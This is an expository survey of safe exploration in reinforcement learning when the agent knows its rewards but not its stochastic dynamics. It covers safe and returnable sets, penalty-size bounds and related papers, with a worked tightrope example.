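# Learning which actions are safe in the long run when rewards are known but stochastic dynamics are not

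## The problem: known rewards, unknown consequences

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns how to act from the results of its own actions. Safe exploration deals with harm during that learning. An ordinary agent finds out that an action is bad by taking it, often many times. This is harmless in a video game, but when the agent is driving a car in traffic or setting drug doses, one bad action can be catastrophic, and excellent behaviour after training doesn't undo the harm.

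In one version of the problem, the agent has the unusual advantage of knowing from the start how good or bad each action is at the moment it is taken. As in most versions, it does not know where its actions lead, so it cannot tell which harmless-looking ones make harm unavoidable later.

### Markov decision processes

The standard model of such an agent is the Markov decision process. For a robot vacuum cleaner on an upstairs landing, the *states* are the floor tiles it can stand on, plus one for lying at the foot of the stairs. The *actions* are the four directions it can drive. Each state-action pair, or "pair" for short, combines a state with an action available in it and has a numerical *reward*: 1 for driving across the dusty tiles by the window, 0 for driving across clean ones, −1 for driving straight off the top step. The *dynamics* give the probability $T(s,a,s')$ that action $a$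 in state $s$ leads to state $s'$. Driving forward nearly always moves the robot one tile on carpet, but on polished wood it might move the robot one tile with probability 0.9 and slide it two tiles with probability 0.1. The process is "Markov" because these probabilities depend only on the current state and action, not on how the robot got there.

A *policy* is a rule that picks an action in every state. To compare policies one adds up the rewards that each would bring on average, with less weight on the later ones. The *discount factor* $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, sets how quickly the weight falls off, and the value of a policy $\pi$ from a starting state $s$ is

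$$V^{\pi}(s) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t R(s_t, a_t)\right],$$

where the agent begins in $s$ and follows $\pi$ from then on. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a reward ten steps away counts for about 0.35 of the same reward now.

### What the agent knows and what it must find out

In *Provably Safe PAC-MDP Exploration Using Analogies*, Roderick, Nagarajan and Kolter (2021) study an agent that has finitely many states and actions and always starts in the same state. The agent knows the reward function $R$, which is deterministic and takes values between −1 and 1, but it does not know the stochastic dynamics. A state-action pair with a negative reward is called *immediately dangerous*. Their algorithm, Analogous Safe-state Exploration (ASE), learns to collect reward while avoiding such pairs throughout.

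The reward function thus defines both what the robot should seek and what it must avoid. Roderick and colleagues combine the two for convenience and note that a separate safety function would also work. Combining them means a designer cannot use a small negative reward to penalize the robot for wasting time or battery power, because the robot would then have to avoid wasting time as strictly as it avoids the stairs.

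Most work on reinforcement learning does not assume that the agent knows its reward function. Roderick and colleagues do, and justify this by noting that engineers write the function themselves in many real problems. The maker of the vacuum cleaner knows without experiment that falling downstairs is bad, but cannot know how slippery a given customer's floor is. *An Experimental Design Perspective on Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2021), which has no special concern for safety, also assumes that the learner knows the reward and uses its samples to learn the transition function (the dynamics).

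Knowing the rewards greatly improves safety because the agent never has to enter a dangerous state to learn that it is dangerous. Without known rewards, the agent must either enter a few dangerous states or infer the danger from other evidence. There is a good deal of research on both approaches.

Knowing the rewards helps only if they correctly describe what is harmful, though. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a tutorial, calls the reward "part of the model, not a fact of nature" and notes that a bad one can produce behaviour that is optimal by the formula but undesirable in the real system. Every guarantee in this setting covers only the harms represented by negative entries in $R$. If the engineer forgot that a cat sleeps on the landing, the robot can run over the cat without violating its guarantee. Even a correct reward function does not settle which actions are safe in the long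 run, since a state-action pair with reward 0 may still lead to a state from which every continuation is harmful.

### The reverse problem: known moves, hidden dangers

Much of the research on safe exploration studies the opposite problem, in which the agent knows where its actions lead but not which places are dangerous. This work goes back to *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause, 2016). Its algorithm, SafeMDP, operates in a finite world where every action has a single result that the agent knows in advance. Each state has a hidden number, its safety feature, and is safe if that number is at least a threshold $h$. The agent begins in a small set of states it already knows are safe, and can noisily measure the feature at states it visits.

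Measurements at visited states give no information about unvisited ones if the safety feature can change arbitrarily between states, so Turchetta and colleagues make two assumptions about its smoothness. They model it with a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over functions that gives a best guess and a margin of error for every state. This model requires a kernel, which is a formula for how similar two states are, and a known bound on how irregular the true function can be relative to that kernel (the bound is on its norm in a "reproducing kernel Hilbert space"). They also assume Lipschitz continuity, which means that the feature changes between two states by at most a constant $L$ times the distance. This second assumption lets the agent identify states that meet the safety threshold before visiting them. Suppose the threshold is 0, the agent is confident that the feature is at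 least 0.6 at its current state, and the feature can change by at most 0.2 per metre. Then the agent can conclude that every state within three metres meets the threshold. SafeMDP enters such a state only if it also has a safe route in and a safe route back.

The experimenters tested SafeMDP on a simulated rover, using real terrain data from a 120-by-70-metre area of Mars divided into one-metre squares. The rover could climb slopes of up to 30°, but they set the safety threshold at a more cautious 25°. The rover started with a movement model that ignored terrain, in which "left" took it one square to the left, and had to learn the heights. Within 525 iterations, SafeMDP explored over 80% of the safely reachable ground and stayed out of a crater that the rover could not have left. A version without the safety threshold drove across the crater's rim and eventually attempted an unsafe action.

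Two papers from 2026 extend this line of work. *Computationally efficient safe exploration in reinforcement learning* (Murali, Deka and Baumann, 2026) keeps the transitions known and deterministic but makes both the safety function and the reward unknown, so the agent learns both from noisy readings. Its smoothness assumption is weaker than SafeMDP's, because it requires both functions to be Lipschitz continuous with a known constant $L$ but sets no separate bound on a kernel norm. Its algorithm, COLSAFE-MDP, replaces the Gaussian process with a weighted average of the readings taken within a distance $\lambda$ of the state being estimated. The margin of error is $L\lambda$ plus a noise term. The noise term shrinks as readings accumulate, but $L\lambda$ remains because neighbouring states may differ by that much. The average is faster to compute because each new reading takes a constant amount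 of work, whereas the work for a Gaussian process grows with the cube of the number of readings.

On a 40-by-40 grid of Martian terrain, COLSAFE-MDP finished exploring in 0.79 seconds with no safety violations, while an earlier Gaussian-process method took 10.73 seconds and had one violation. Murali and colleagues also report that COLSAFE-MDP certified 1,979 states as safe, compared with 674 for the earlier method. But the grid they describe has only 1,600 cells, about a sixth of which were unsafe in this experiment, so 1,979 cannot be a count of distinct safe cells. The difference in running time does not depend on that count.

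*Safe Stochastic Explorer* (Shinde, Hirsch and colleagues, 2026) is closer to the example of the vacuum cleaner on polished wood, because the robot's moves have random outcomes. The robot is given the probabilities of each move's outcomes and the safety threshold. It learns the safety function with a Gaussian process, again assuming a bounded kernel norm, which implies Lipschitz continuity. In the discrete version, an action that takes the robot into new territory is acceptable only if *every* state it could lead to passes the safety test.

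Shinde and colleagues tested that version in 80 trials across eight maps. Because of noise, the robot made its intended move only 35% of the time and otherwise veered off diagonally. It reached the goal in every trial without violating the threshold, while a baseline that planned as though moves were certain violated it in 65% of trials. This is good evidence of an improvement, but it is still compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true violation rate of nearly 4%. In a continuous version, where the method drops the requirement of a safe way back and approximates the rest, the violation rate was 6.82%, against 49.8% for the baseline. The researchers attribute the remaining failures mainly to poorly chosen settings of the Gaussian process, and they list reliance on such prior knowledge as a limitation of the method.

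Shinde and colleagues can check every state an action might lead to because they give the robot the transition probabilities. An agent that knows all the rewards but none of the probabilities can't run this check. It can tell which states are dangerous, but not which ones its actions might lead to. Knowing that danger varies smoothly between states doesn't help, since the agent already knows where the dangers are. It has to learn how actions behave, which means learning a whole set of probabilities for each state-action pair, whereas SafeMDP had to learn one number per state.

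### Safety over a whole run

Roderick and colleagues use a strict definition of safe learning, which requires that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, $R(s_t,a_t) \ge 0$ at every time step $t$ of a run that may go on forever.

"With high probability" refers to this $1-\delta$, where the designer picks the small number $\delta$ in advance. The probability is over complete runs. With $\delta = 0.05$, if learning were restarted from scratch a hundred times, we should expect at most five runs to contain any harm, however long they lasted. An agent that learns from samples cannot avoid some allowance of this kind, because samples can be unrepresentative. For example, if the robot slides on a floor one time in ten, about one in two hundred sets of fifty trials will contain no slide.

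A per-step safety guarantee is much weaker than one that covers the whole run. If each step carries an independent risk of 0.001, the chance of getting through 1,000 steps without harm is $0.999^{1000}$, or about 0.37. After 10,000 steps, which a robot acting once a second reaches in under three hours, it is about 0.000045. Roderick and colleagues warn that under a per-step guarantee a long enough run is certain to include a dangerous action. Strictly, that follows only if the risk recurs at each step. A bound of *at most* 0.001 per step also holds for an agent that is perfectly safe, or for one that fails at every step in one run out of a thousand and never in the others. But the bound does not rule out a risk that recurs at each step, and a buyer of the robot would want that ruled out.

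Other recent work on unknown stochastic dynamics offers a weaker guarantee. In *Safely Learning Controlled Stochastic Dynamics*, Brogat-Motte, Rudi and Bonalli (2025) study systems that move continuously under random disturbance, with a safe region that the designer specifies beforehand. They describe their aim as keeping trajectories inside the region with high probability, but their formula measures only the probability of being inside at a single moment, evaluated at the moment when that probability is lowest. Suppose each of a hundred runs strays outside exactly once, each at a different one of a hundred moments. At every moment 99 of the runs are inside, so the measure is 0.99, but no run is safe from beginning to end.

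*Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (Wendl, As and colleagues, 2026) requires the expected total of future costs, discounted in the same way as rewards, to stay within a fixed budget in every episode of learning. The agent switches to a cautious policy whenever its pessimistic forecast would exceed that budget. Because of discounting, late harm counts for little: with $\gamma = 0.95$, a harm at step 100 has about 0.006 of the weight of the same harm at the start. A budget of zero would rule out harm, but the paper's analysis assumes that the best permitted policy stays strictly below the budget, which is impossible at zero because costs are never negative. A budget seems suitable for wear on a gearbox, but it is a poor fit for the cases Roderick and colleagues have in mind, such as health care and self-driving cars, where one dangerous action may do irreversible harm.

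A safety guarantee can cover an unlimited run if all of the risk comes from errors in the agent's estimates. If the agent takes only actions that cannot lead to harm when its estimates are right, the run can go wrong only if some estimate is wrong, and further steps add no risk of their own. In their proof, Murali and colleagues allot a failure probability of $\delta/(2|\mathcal{S}|)$ to each of the two unknown functions at each of the $|\mathcal{S}|$ states. They use error bounds that hold simultaneously at all times, so the total failure probability stays within $\delta$ however long the rover drives.

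Turchetta and colleagues also prove a safety guarantee for the whole run, which requires multiplying the margin of error by a factor that grows as measurements accumulate. Because the full guarantee makes the rover very cautious, they fixed the factor at 2 in their Mars experiment and aimed for safety "per iteration rather than jointly". The absence of safety violations in that experiment is therefore evidence that the looser setting worked on that terrain, but it does not test the theorem.

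The same approach is harder to apply when the dynamics are unknown and random. The agent has to find actions that have exactly zero probability of leading to unavoidable harm, and the reward function does not identify them.

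## How an action without a penalty can make harm unavoidable

If a reward function penalizes a tightrope walker only for hitting the ground, the step that makes her lose her balance has a reward of 0, the same as a steady step. Roderick and colleagues use this example to explain what they call "delayed danger", in which the penalty comes only after the harm has become unavoidable.

*Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future* (Thomas, Luo and Ma, 2022) gives the example of a car that has not yet hit a pedestrian but is going too fast to stop in time, even if it brakes immediately. The paper calls such a state *irrecoverable*.

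Looking a few steps ahead does not always solve the problem. *Searching for Optimal Runtime Assurance via Reachability and Reinforcement Learning* (Miller, Zeitler and colleagues, 2023) studies aircraft in which a backup controller can take over from an experimental one. In a common design, the backup takes over when a simulation predicts that the aircraft will soon enter an unsafe state under the experimental controller. The paper shows with counterexamples that this can be too late, because inertia may already have made the violation inevitable. The switch has to happen while the aircraft is in a state from which the backup can keep it safe forever. Engineers usually need a model of the aircraft to compute which states those are.

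### Closed sets and safe sets

Roderick and colleagues define safety for state-action pairs rather than states, because a single state can have both a harmless action and a fatal one. They call a set $Z$ of pairs *closed* if, for every pair $(s,a)$ in $Z$ and every state $s'$ with $T(s,a,s')>0$, there is an action $a'$ with $(s',a')$ in $Z$. A *safe set* is a closed set in which every pair has a non-negative reward.

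An agent that starts in a state with an action in $Z$ can keep choosing actions in $Z$ forever. If it takes an action in $Z$ at step $t$, every state it could land in also has an action in $Z$, because $Z$ is closed, so it can choose from $Z$ again at step $t+1$. By induction, this holds at every step. If $Z$ is a safe set, an agent that always chooses from $Z$ therefore never receives a negative reward, however the random outcomes turn out.

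The agent can still leave a safe set by choosing an action outside it. Closedness guarantees only that random transitions will never force the agent to leave.

### Finding the largest safe set when the dynamics are known

If the agent knew the dynamics, it could find every safe pair by deletion:

1. Delete every pair with a negative reward.
2. Delete every remaining pair that has a non-zero probability of leading to a state with no actions left.
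3. Repeat step 2 until nothing changes.

The procedure must stop, because there are finitely many pairs and every round except the last deletes at least one.

In this example, a tightrope walker can be in one of six states. A is her platform, B is the near end of the rope, and C is the far platform. D is the moment after she loses her balance, E is a ledge with no way back, and F is the ground.

| State | Action | Next state | Reward | Result |
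|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | stay | A | 0 | kept |
| A | go | B | 0 | kept |
| B | back | A | 0 | kept |
| B | walk | C (0.8) or B (0.2) | 0 | kept |
| B | rush | C (0.9) or D (0.1) | 1 | deleted in round 3 |
| C | rest | C | 1 | kept |
| C | return | B | 0 | kept |
| C | leap | E | 0 | kept |
| D | struggle | D (0.5) or F (0.5) | 0 | deleted in round 2 |
| D | slide | F | 0 | deleted in round 2 |
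| E | sit | E | 0 | kept |
| F | only action | the run ends | −1 | deleted in round 1 |

The only pair with a negative reward is the one at F, so it is deleted first, which leaves F with no actions. Both actions at D can lead to F, so they are deleted next. That leaves D with no actions, so rush is deleted too. B still has back and walk, so the deletions stop there, with eight of the twelve pairs left. The eight include leap, even though a walker who leaps to E can never return.

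Struggling at D might keep the walker up for a while, but her chance of lasting $n$ struggles is $0.5^n$, which approaches zero as $n$ grows. If struggling kept her at D with probability 1, she would wobble forever without hitting the ground. The procedure would then keep both the struggle and rush actions.

The surviving pairs form a safe set because none has a negative reward and none can lead to a state without a surviving action. They also form the *largest* safe set. Suppose the procedure deleted some pairs of another safe set $Z$, and consider the first pair of $Z$ that it deleted. Its reward is not negative, so the procedure must have deleted it because it could lead to a state with no actions left. But $Z$ is closed, so that state had an action in $Z$, which the procedure had not yet deleted. This is a contradiction, so the surviving pairs include every safe set.

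Conversely, once the agent takes a deleted pair, no policy can rule out harm. Each deleted pair either has a negative reward or has some chance of leading to a state whose actions were all deleted in earlier rounds. The same is true of every action in that state, and since each step leads to pairs deleted earlier, the chain ends at a negative reward. Harm may not be certain, though. A walker who rushes reaches the far platform nine times out of ten, and harm becomes certain only at D. But rushing is still too dangerous under a standard that allows no chance of harm.

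Control theorists have a similar concept for states, the *viability kernel*, which is the set of states from which a system can avoid failure forever. *Safe Value Functions* (Massiani, Heim and colleagues, 2021) uses this concept, and *Viability of Future Actions* (Massiani, von Rohr and colleagues, 2025) also uses a version for state-action pairs. Both papers assume deterministic dynamics, so each pair has only one next state to check.

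### Why only the support matters

The deletion procedure depends only on which transition probabilities are above zero. The same eight pairs would survive whether Rush led to D with probability 0.5 or 0.0001. The agent therefore needs to know only the *support* of each pair, the set of next states with non-zero probability.

*Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives* (2024) applies the same fact to a wider class of goals, which can include requirements such as visiting a place again and again. If the support is known, one can write a reward function that is 1 in certain "good" states and 0 elsewhere. Any policy that maximizes the long-run average of this reward also has the best chance of achieving the goal, whatever the non-zero probabilities are.

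The drawback is that raising a probability from zero to even a tiny value can greatly change the result. If walk had a one-in-a-million chance of leading to D, the procedure would delete walk as well, and the walker would have no safe way across the rope. *Policy Synthesis and Reinforcement Learning for Discounted LTL* (2023) identifies this sensitivity as a significant obstacle to learning safe behaviour when the probabilities are unknown.

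### Why maximizing discounted reward gives a different answer

In the example, an agent that maximizes its discounted reward with a discount factor of 0.9 rushes, even though the reward function penalizes harm.

Resting at C forever is worth $1/(1-0.9)=10$. At D the best option is to struggle, which postpones the fall and is worth $-0.45/0.55\approx-0.82$. Rushing from B is therefore worth

$$1+0.9\,(0.9\times 10-0.1\times 0.82)\approx 9.03.$$

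The value $w$ of walking from B until an attempt succeeds satisfies $w=0.9\,(0.8\times 10+0.2w)$, so $w=7.2/0.82\approx 8.78$. The optimal policy is to rush, despite a 10% chance of reaching a state where harm is certain. Rushing gives an immediate reward of 1, while the risk of a fall lowers its value by about 0.97. Most of that loss is reward that the walker would miss at C. The penalty accounts for only about 0.07, because it is unlikely and delayed.

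The obvious remedy is a larger penalty. If the penalty at F is $P$ instead of 1, rushing is worth about $9.1-0.0736P$, so walking is better once $P$ exceeds about 4.34. (Roderick and colleagues keep rewards between −1 and 1, so in their setting a designer would get the same effect by shrinking the rewards for rush and rest to below about 0.23.)

The threshold of 4.34 depends on probabilities that the agent doesn't know. If rush led to D with probability 0.01 instead of 0.1, the penalty would have to exceed about 153. With probability 0.001, it would have to exceed about 1,640. If instead struggling kept the walker at D with probability 0.99 rather than 0.5, the threshold would rise from 4.34 to about 43, because a later fall counts for less. The safe set is the same in all these cases.

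Making the agent more patient has the same weakness. In the original example, with a penalty of only 1, a discount factor of 0.93 is enough to make walking the better choice, mainly because the walker would lose all her future rewards at C if she fell. But if rush led to D with probability 0.001, the discount factor would have to be above about 0.999.

### How large a penalty is enough

Massiani, Heim and colleagues prove that some finite penalty is always enough if the dynamics are deterministic and there is a limit $T_f$ on how long a doomed system can put off failure. In discrete time, any penalty above the following value works:

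$$p^\star=\frac{1}{\gamma^{T_f}}\left[R_{\text{doomed}}\,\frac{1-\gamma^{T_f+1}}{1-\gamma}+\frac{R_{\text{out}}-R_{\text{in}}}{\gamma}-V_{\min}\right].$$

$R_{\text{doomed}}$ is the largest reward available in a doomed state. $R_{\text{out}}$ is the largest reward for any pair that does not keep the system in the viability kernel, and $R_{\text{in}}$ is the smallest reward for a pair that does. $V_{\min}$ is the lowest value of any state in the kernel under the best safe policy. Penalties larger than $p^\star$ also work, and they don't change which safe policy is best.

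The factor $1/\gamma^{T_f}$ makes up for the discounting of a penalty that arrives $T_f$ steps late, so the required penalty grows exponentially with the delay. With $\gamma=0.9$, the factor is about 2.9 for a ten-step delay and about 37,600 for a hundred-step delay.

Massiani and colleagues also calculated the penalties needed in a simplified model of a satellite, which fails if it crashes or drifts out of radio range. With a reward of 1 at the target orbit and 0 everywhere else, any positive penalty was enough. A reward of 1 for being near the right height at any speed required a penalty of 111, because the satellite could collect that reward on the way to failure. A reward function that discouraged high speeds and heavy use of the thruster required 136. An engineer would struggle to guess these penalties from the reward functions alone.

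Thomas and colleagues derive a simpler formula, also for deterministic dynamics. In their version, an unsafe state traps the agent and costs it $C$ at every later step, and an irrecoverable state leads to an unsafe one within $H^*$ steps. They compare the most that an agent can earn after an unsafe action with the least that it can earn by staying safe, and find that safe actions are always better if

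$$C>\frac{r_{\max}-r_{\min}}{\gamma^{H^*}}-r_{\max},$$

where $r_{\max}$ and $r_{\min}$ are the largest and smallest possible rewards.

They also sketch an extension to stochastic dynamics, but the calculation is flawed. They call a pair "$p$-irrecoverable" if even the best policy has a chance of at least $p$ of eventual harm, and they assume that every such pair leads to harm within $H$ steps with probability at least $q$. Their formula for $C$ divides by $q\gamma^H-p$, which is negative because, as they note, $q$ cannot exceed $p$. Dividing by a negative number reverses the inequality, so if $r_{\max}$ is positive, no penalty satisfies their condition.

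The calculation does work if safe actions carry no risk at all, as Roderick and colleagues require. Repeating the same steps for that case gives

$$C>\frac{r_{\max}-r_{\min}}{q\,\gamma^{H}}-r_{\max}.$$

This is the deterministic formula with an extra $q$ in the denominator, so if the smallest chance of harm is a hundred times smaller, the sufficient penalty is about a hundred times larger.

Miller and colleagues give a similar penalty for stochastic dynamics, $r_{\max}/(p\gamma^n(1-\gamma))$, and use the smallest non-zero transition probability to bound $p$. An agent that knows a lower bound on that probability can therefore calculate a sufficient penalty without knowing anything else about the dynamics, but the penalty may be enormous. In the tightrope example, the smallest non-zero probability is 0.1, and any policy that can reach F has a path to it of at most five moves. Without further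 information, the agent can only assume that such a path has a probability of at least $0.1^5$. The formula then gives a penalty of about 1.7 million, although any penalty above 4.34 would be enough.

### Can the designer simply choose a huge penalty?

In theory, a penalty larger than necessary leaves the best safe policy unchanged, but in practice it can make learning slower or worse. When Thomas and colleagues raised $C$ in experiments with simulated walking robots, the robots had fewer safety violations but took longer to learn the task. *Safety Representations for Safer Policy Learning* (2025) describes a more extreme case, in which an agent penalized for early failures soon stopped exploring. It moved back and forth between two states and never reached its goal.

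In *ROSARL*, Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues (2023) therefore look for the smallest penalty that makes the optimal policy as safe as possible. They study stochastic tasks without discounting, in which the agent must eventually reach a safe or unsafe end state. Their penalty is proportional to $D/C$. Here $D$ is the longest expected time that any policy takes to finish, and $C$ (no longer a cost) is the environment's "controllability", which measures how much the choice of policy affects the chance of ending safely. Calculating $D$ or $C$ directly requires knowing the dynamics. The formula also gives no finite penalty if two different policies have the same chance of safety from every state, because $C$ is then zero. In the tightrope example, this happens with policies that differ only in whether the walker struggles or slides at state D.

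*A Framework for Transforming Specifications in Reinforcement Learning* (Alur, Bansal and colleagues, 2021) shows that the problem goes beyond the choice of penalty. It considers methods that translate a goal, stated in formal logic, into discounted rewards without knowing the transition probabilities. It proves that no such method works for every goal if the optimal policies must be right for all possible probabilities. For safety goals, it also proves that no translation into discounted rewards can guarantee that a nearly optimal policy is nearly as safe as possible, even if the translation may alter the decision process itself.

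An infinite penalty avoids the problem of deciding how large the penalty should be, because any non-zero chance of an infinite loss makes the expected loss infinite. *Economic Model Predictive Control as a Solution to Markov Decision Processes* (2024) describes this as the usual way to handle strict safety limits. Pairs outside a certain set then have infinitely bad values, much as the deletion procedure removes them. *The Weakest Link* (2026), which applies the idea to training language models, shows that the optimal policy obeys its limit with probability 1 as long as some policy has a finite value. If no policy does, the limit is impossible to meet. But a learning algorithm that averages numerical rewards can't work with an infinite one, and the agent would still need to know which probabilities are exactly zero.

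Some common learning algorithms can't be made completely safe by any finite penalty. Massiani, von Rohr and colleagues study *entropy regularization*, which rewards an agent for keeping its choice of actions random. The resulting policy picks each action with a probability proportional to $\exp(q/\alpha)$, where $q$ is the action's estimated value and $\alpha$ sets the amount of randomness. This probability is never zero when $q$ is finite, so the agent always has some chance of choosing a fatal action. Massiani and colleagues prove that a large enough finite penalty still makes the *most likely* action in each state safe, so a designer could train with the random policy and then have the agent always take its most likely action.

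### Judging safety separately from reward

Massiani, Heim and colleagues point out that if every ordinary reward is set to zero, any positive penalty is enough to find the safe set using discounted rewards. This also works with stochastic dynamics. If the only reward in the tightrope example is the −1 at F, all eight surviving pairs have a value of exactly 0 when the agent acts as safely as possible afterwards. Rush has a value of about −0.07, and the pairs at D and F have even lower values. Once the agent has found the pairs with value 0, it can maximize the original rewards using only those pairs, so it never has to weigh reward against harm.

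Discounting still causes mistakes when the agent compares one unsafe action with another. With a discount factor of 0.9, certain harm in 50 steps has a weight of about 0.005, so the agent would prefer it to a 1% chance of immediate harm. *Synthesizing POMDP Policies* (2026) notes that discounted rewards can't represent safety goals exactly, but can approximate them as closely as desired as the discount factor approaches 1. *RECREG* (2026) avoids the problem by discounting only at unsafe states, so that a delay before the first harm doesn't reduce its weight. The optimal policy then has the lowest possible probability of ever reaching an unsafe state. *Probabilistic Safety Guarantee for Stochastic Control Systems Using Average Reward MDPs* (2025) replaces discounted reward with average reward per step, so it can find states that are safe with high probability as well as completely safe ones.

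These methods describe how an agent should behave once it knows enough about the dynamics, but a penalty doesn't protect the agent while it is still learning them. The robots that Thomas and colleagues trained had far fewer safety violations than those trained with several earlier methods, but they still had some. In one environment that Nangue Tasse and colleagues tested, the agent had to cross a grid containing lava, and its moves sometimes went astray. It started without a suitable penalty and raised its estimate of the penalty partly by falling into the lava. A tightrope walker can't learn by falling, so she needs to know that rushing can lead to D before she ever rushes.

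## Why the safe region must allow a return

A tightrope walker who leaps to the ledge E can sit there forever without falling, with a reward of 0. But she can't leave, so if she later learns that resting on the far platform gives a reward of 1 per step, she can't use that knowledge. Roderick and colleagues exclude such places from the region their agent tries to learn. Every action in that region must leave the agent able to return, without harm, to a place it knew was safe at the start.

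The designer describes that place with an *initial safe set*, $Z_0$, and gives it to the agent before learning begins. Without such prior knowledge, the agent could not justify even its first action. In the tightrope example, let $Z_0$ contain the actions *stay* and *go* at platform A, and *back* at B, the near end of the rope. These three state-action pairs have no negative rewards and lead only to A and B, so they form a safe set.

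Six of the eight pairs in the largest safe set allow a safe return to $Z_0$. A walker who walks or rests ends up at B or C, and from C she can return to B and go back to A. Leap and sit both leave her on the ledge for good. Requiring a return removes these two and keeps stay, go, back, walk, rest and return.

### Returnable and communicating sets

Formally, the *returnable safe set* $Z_{\text{safe}}$ contains every pair $(s,a)$ for which some policy $\pi$ satisfies

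$$P\big[\,(s_t,a_t)\in Z_0 \text{ for some } t\ge 0,\ \text{and } R(s_t,a_t)\ge 0 \text{ for all } t \;\big|\; \pi,\ (s_0,a_0)=(s,a)\big]=1.$$

The agent takes action $a$ in state $s$ and follows $\pi$ from then on. The return may take any number of steps, but it must happen with probability 1.

This set is a safe set in the earlier sense because its rewards are non-negative by definition and it is closed. If a pair in the set can lead to a state $s'$, the agent must be able to get back safely from $s'$, since otherwise the return would not be certain. So $s'$ also has an action in the set.

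Roderick and colleagues also need the agent to be able to move freely within the set. A closed set $Z$ is *communicating* if, for every state $s'$ in $Z$, some policy that uses only actions in $Z$ reaches $s'$ with probability 1 from every state in $Z$. The textbook definition requires only a positive chance of getting from any state to any other, which is equivalent when there are finitely many states. Suppose that from every state in $Z$ the agent has at least a chance $p > 0$ of reaching $s'$ within $n$ steps. Because $Z$ is closed, a failed attempt leaves the agent in $Z$, where it can try again. The chance that $k$ attempts all fail is at most $(1-p)^k$, which approaches zero as $k$ grows.

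Roderick and colleagues assume that both $Z_0$ and $Z_{\text{safe}}$ are communicating, which means that the agent can try every action in $Z_0$ without getting stuck and can reach every pair in $Z_{\text{safe}}$ from $Z_0$. In the example, the second assumption would fail if walk had a one-in-a-million chance of landing the walker on the ledge, because walk would no longer be returnable. Rest and return at C would still qualify, since a walker at C could get home, but she would have no permitted way to reach C. The assumption is mild, because the agent always starts in $Z_0$ and a designer can ignore pairs that the agent could never reach. The definition of returnable is strict, however, since even this tiny chance of a harmless dead end would shrink the walker's usable region from six pairs to three.

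### True and false safe islands

Sitting on the ledge never hurts the walker, so avoiding harm is not enough to justify the return requirement. Roderick and colleagues justify it by their second goal for the agent, near-optimal behaviour. They use a standard called PAC-MDP ("probably approximately correct" learning in a Markov decision process), which limits the number of steps at which the agent's expected future reward is more than a small amount $\epsilon$ below that of the best permitted policy.

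A region is a *safe island* if the agent can stay there without harm but knows no safe way out. The island is *true* if no safe way out exists, and *false* if one exists but the agent has not established that it is safe.

A true island does not stop the agent from meeting the standard. The ledge E is such an island. Once the walker is on it, the best safe policy also stays there, so she can match that policy for the rest of the run.

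Suppose the ledge also has an action, climb, which always takes the walker safely to B. If she doesn't know where climb leads, the ledge becomes a false island. With a discount factor of 0.9, climbing and then walking across to rest at C is worth about 7.9, while sitting is worth 0. But she must not try climb until she has evidence that it is safe, and sitting gives her none. On platform A she might have practised on something that behaves like climb, but a small ledge may have nothing similar. She could sit there forever, falling short by about 7.9 at every step, so no finite limit on the number of bad steps would hold. This is why the agent must verify a way back before it treats a new region as safe.

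The claim that a true island does no damage depends on how PAC-MDP measures success, which is by comparing the agent with the best policy from the agent's current state. Entering a trap can therefore count against the agent at steps up to and including the one where it enters, but not afterwards, because the best policy would then be trapped too. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) criticize measures of this type in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*. They describe a "Heaven or Hell" problem in which one action leads to high reward forever and another to low reward forever, and the agent can't tell which is which. An agent that picks Hell counts as a success under such a measure, because all its later actions are equally good.

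### What the requirement costs

False islands are a reason for the agent to check for a way back before it enters a region, but not a reason to exclude true islands. Some true islands may be excellent places to end up, and a broader definition of $Z_{\text{safe}}$ could include them.

Roderick and colleagues considered letting the best safe policy end in a true island, but rejected the idea as impractical. The agent would have to find and enter such islands while avoiding the false ones. To tell the two apart, it would have to examine every exit from every island and show that none is safe. They accept that an exhaustive algorithm could do this in theory, but determining the safety of every state-action pair would take a lot of work in many practical settings. So they compare their agent only with the best policy that stays within the returnable set.

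In the original tightrope example, requiring a return loses no reward because sitting on the ledge earns 0. Suppose instead that sitting earned 1 per step and resting at C earned 0.5. Starting from A, the best returnable policy would be worth about 3.95. A policy that crossed the rope, leapt to the ledge and stayed there would be just as safe and worth about 7.11. The agent could therefore satisfy its guarantee in full while earning little more than half of the reward it could safely have earned.

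The definition works poorly for tasks that require an irreversible action. A probe meant to land on a moon and stay there cannot return to orbit, so the landing is outside $Z_{\text{safe}}$ no matter how safe it is.

Dropping the return requirement can also limit exploration. Turchetta and colleagues tested a version of their simulated Mars rover that obeyed the limit on slopes but did not check for a way back. It soon reached a place with no safe path to its next target and explored very little.

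### Safety defined as the ability to return

Before either method, *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes* (Moldovan and Abbeel, 2012) defined exploration as safe if the agent can get back. Roderick and colleagues knew of no other earlier work on safe exploration under unknown stochastic dynamics.

Moldovan and Abbeel start from a flaw in standard exploration algorithms. These algorithms favour rarely visited states, and their guarantees assume that the environment is *ergodic*, meaning that any state can be reached from any other by following some policy. Every mistake in such an environment can eventually be repaired. The assumption fails for a robot helicopter learning to fly, because the helicopter can't recover from a crash by itself.

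They describe the agent's uncertainty with a *belief* $\beta$, a probability distribution over all the dynamics that the environment might have. The agent leaves its home state $s_0$ under an outbound policy $\pi_o$. At a random time $T$ it receives a recall signal and switches to a return policy $\pi_r$. The outbound policy is safe if some return policy satisfies

$$\mathbb{E}_{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}^{P}_{s_0,\pi_o}\Big[\mathbb{E}^{P}_{S_T,\pi_r}[B_{s_0}]\Big]\ \ge\ 1-\delta,$$

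where $P$ is one possible set of transition probabilities, $S_T$ is the agent's state at the recall, and $B_{s_0}$ is 1 if the agent gets home and 0 if it never does. The left-hand side is the chance of getting home, averaged over the belief. (Moldovan and Abbeel write $\delta$ for the required chance itself. Here $\delta$ is the permitted chance of failure, as it is for Roderick and colleagues.)

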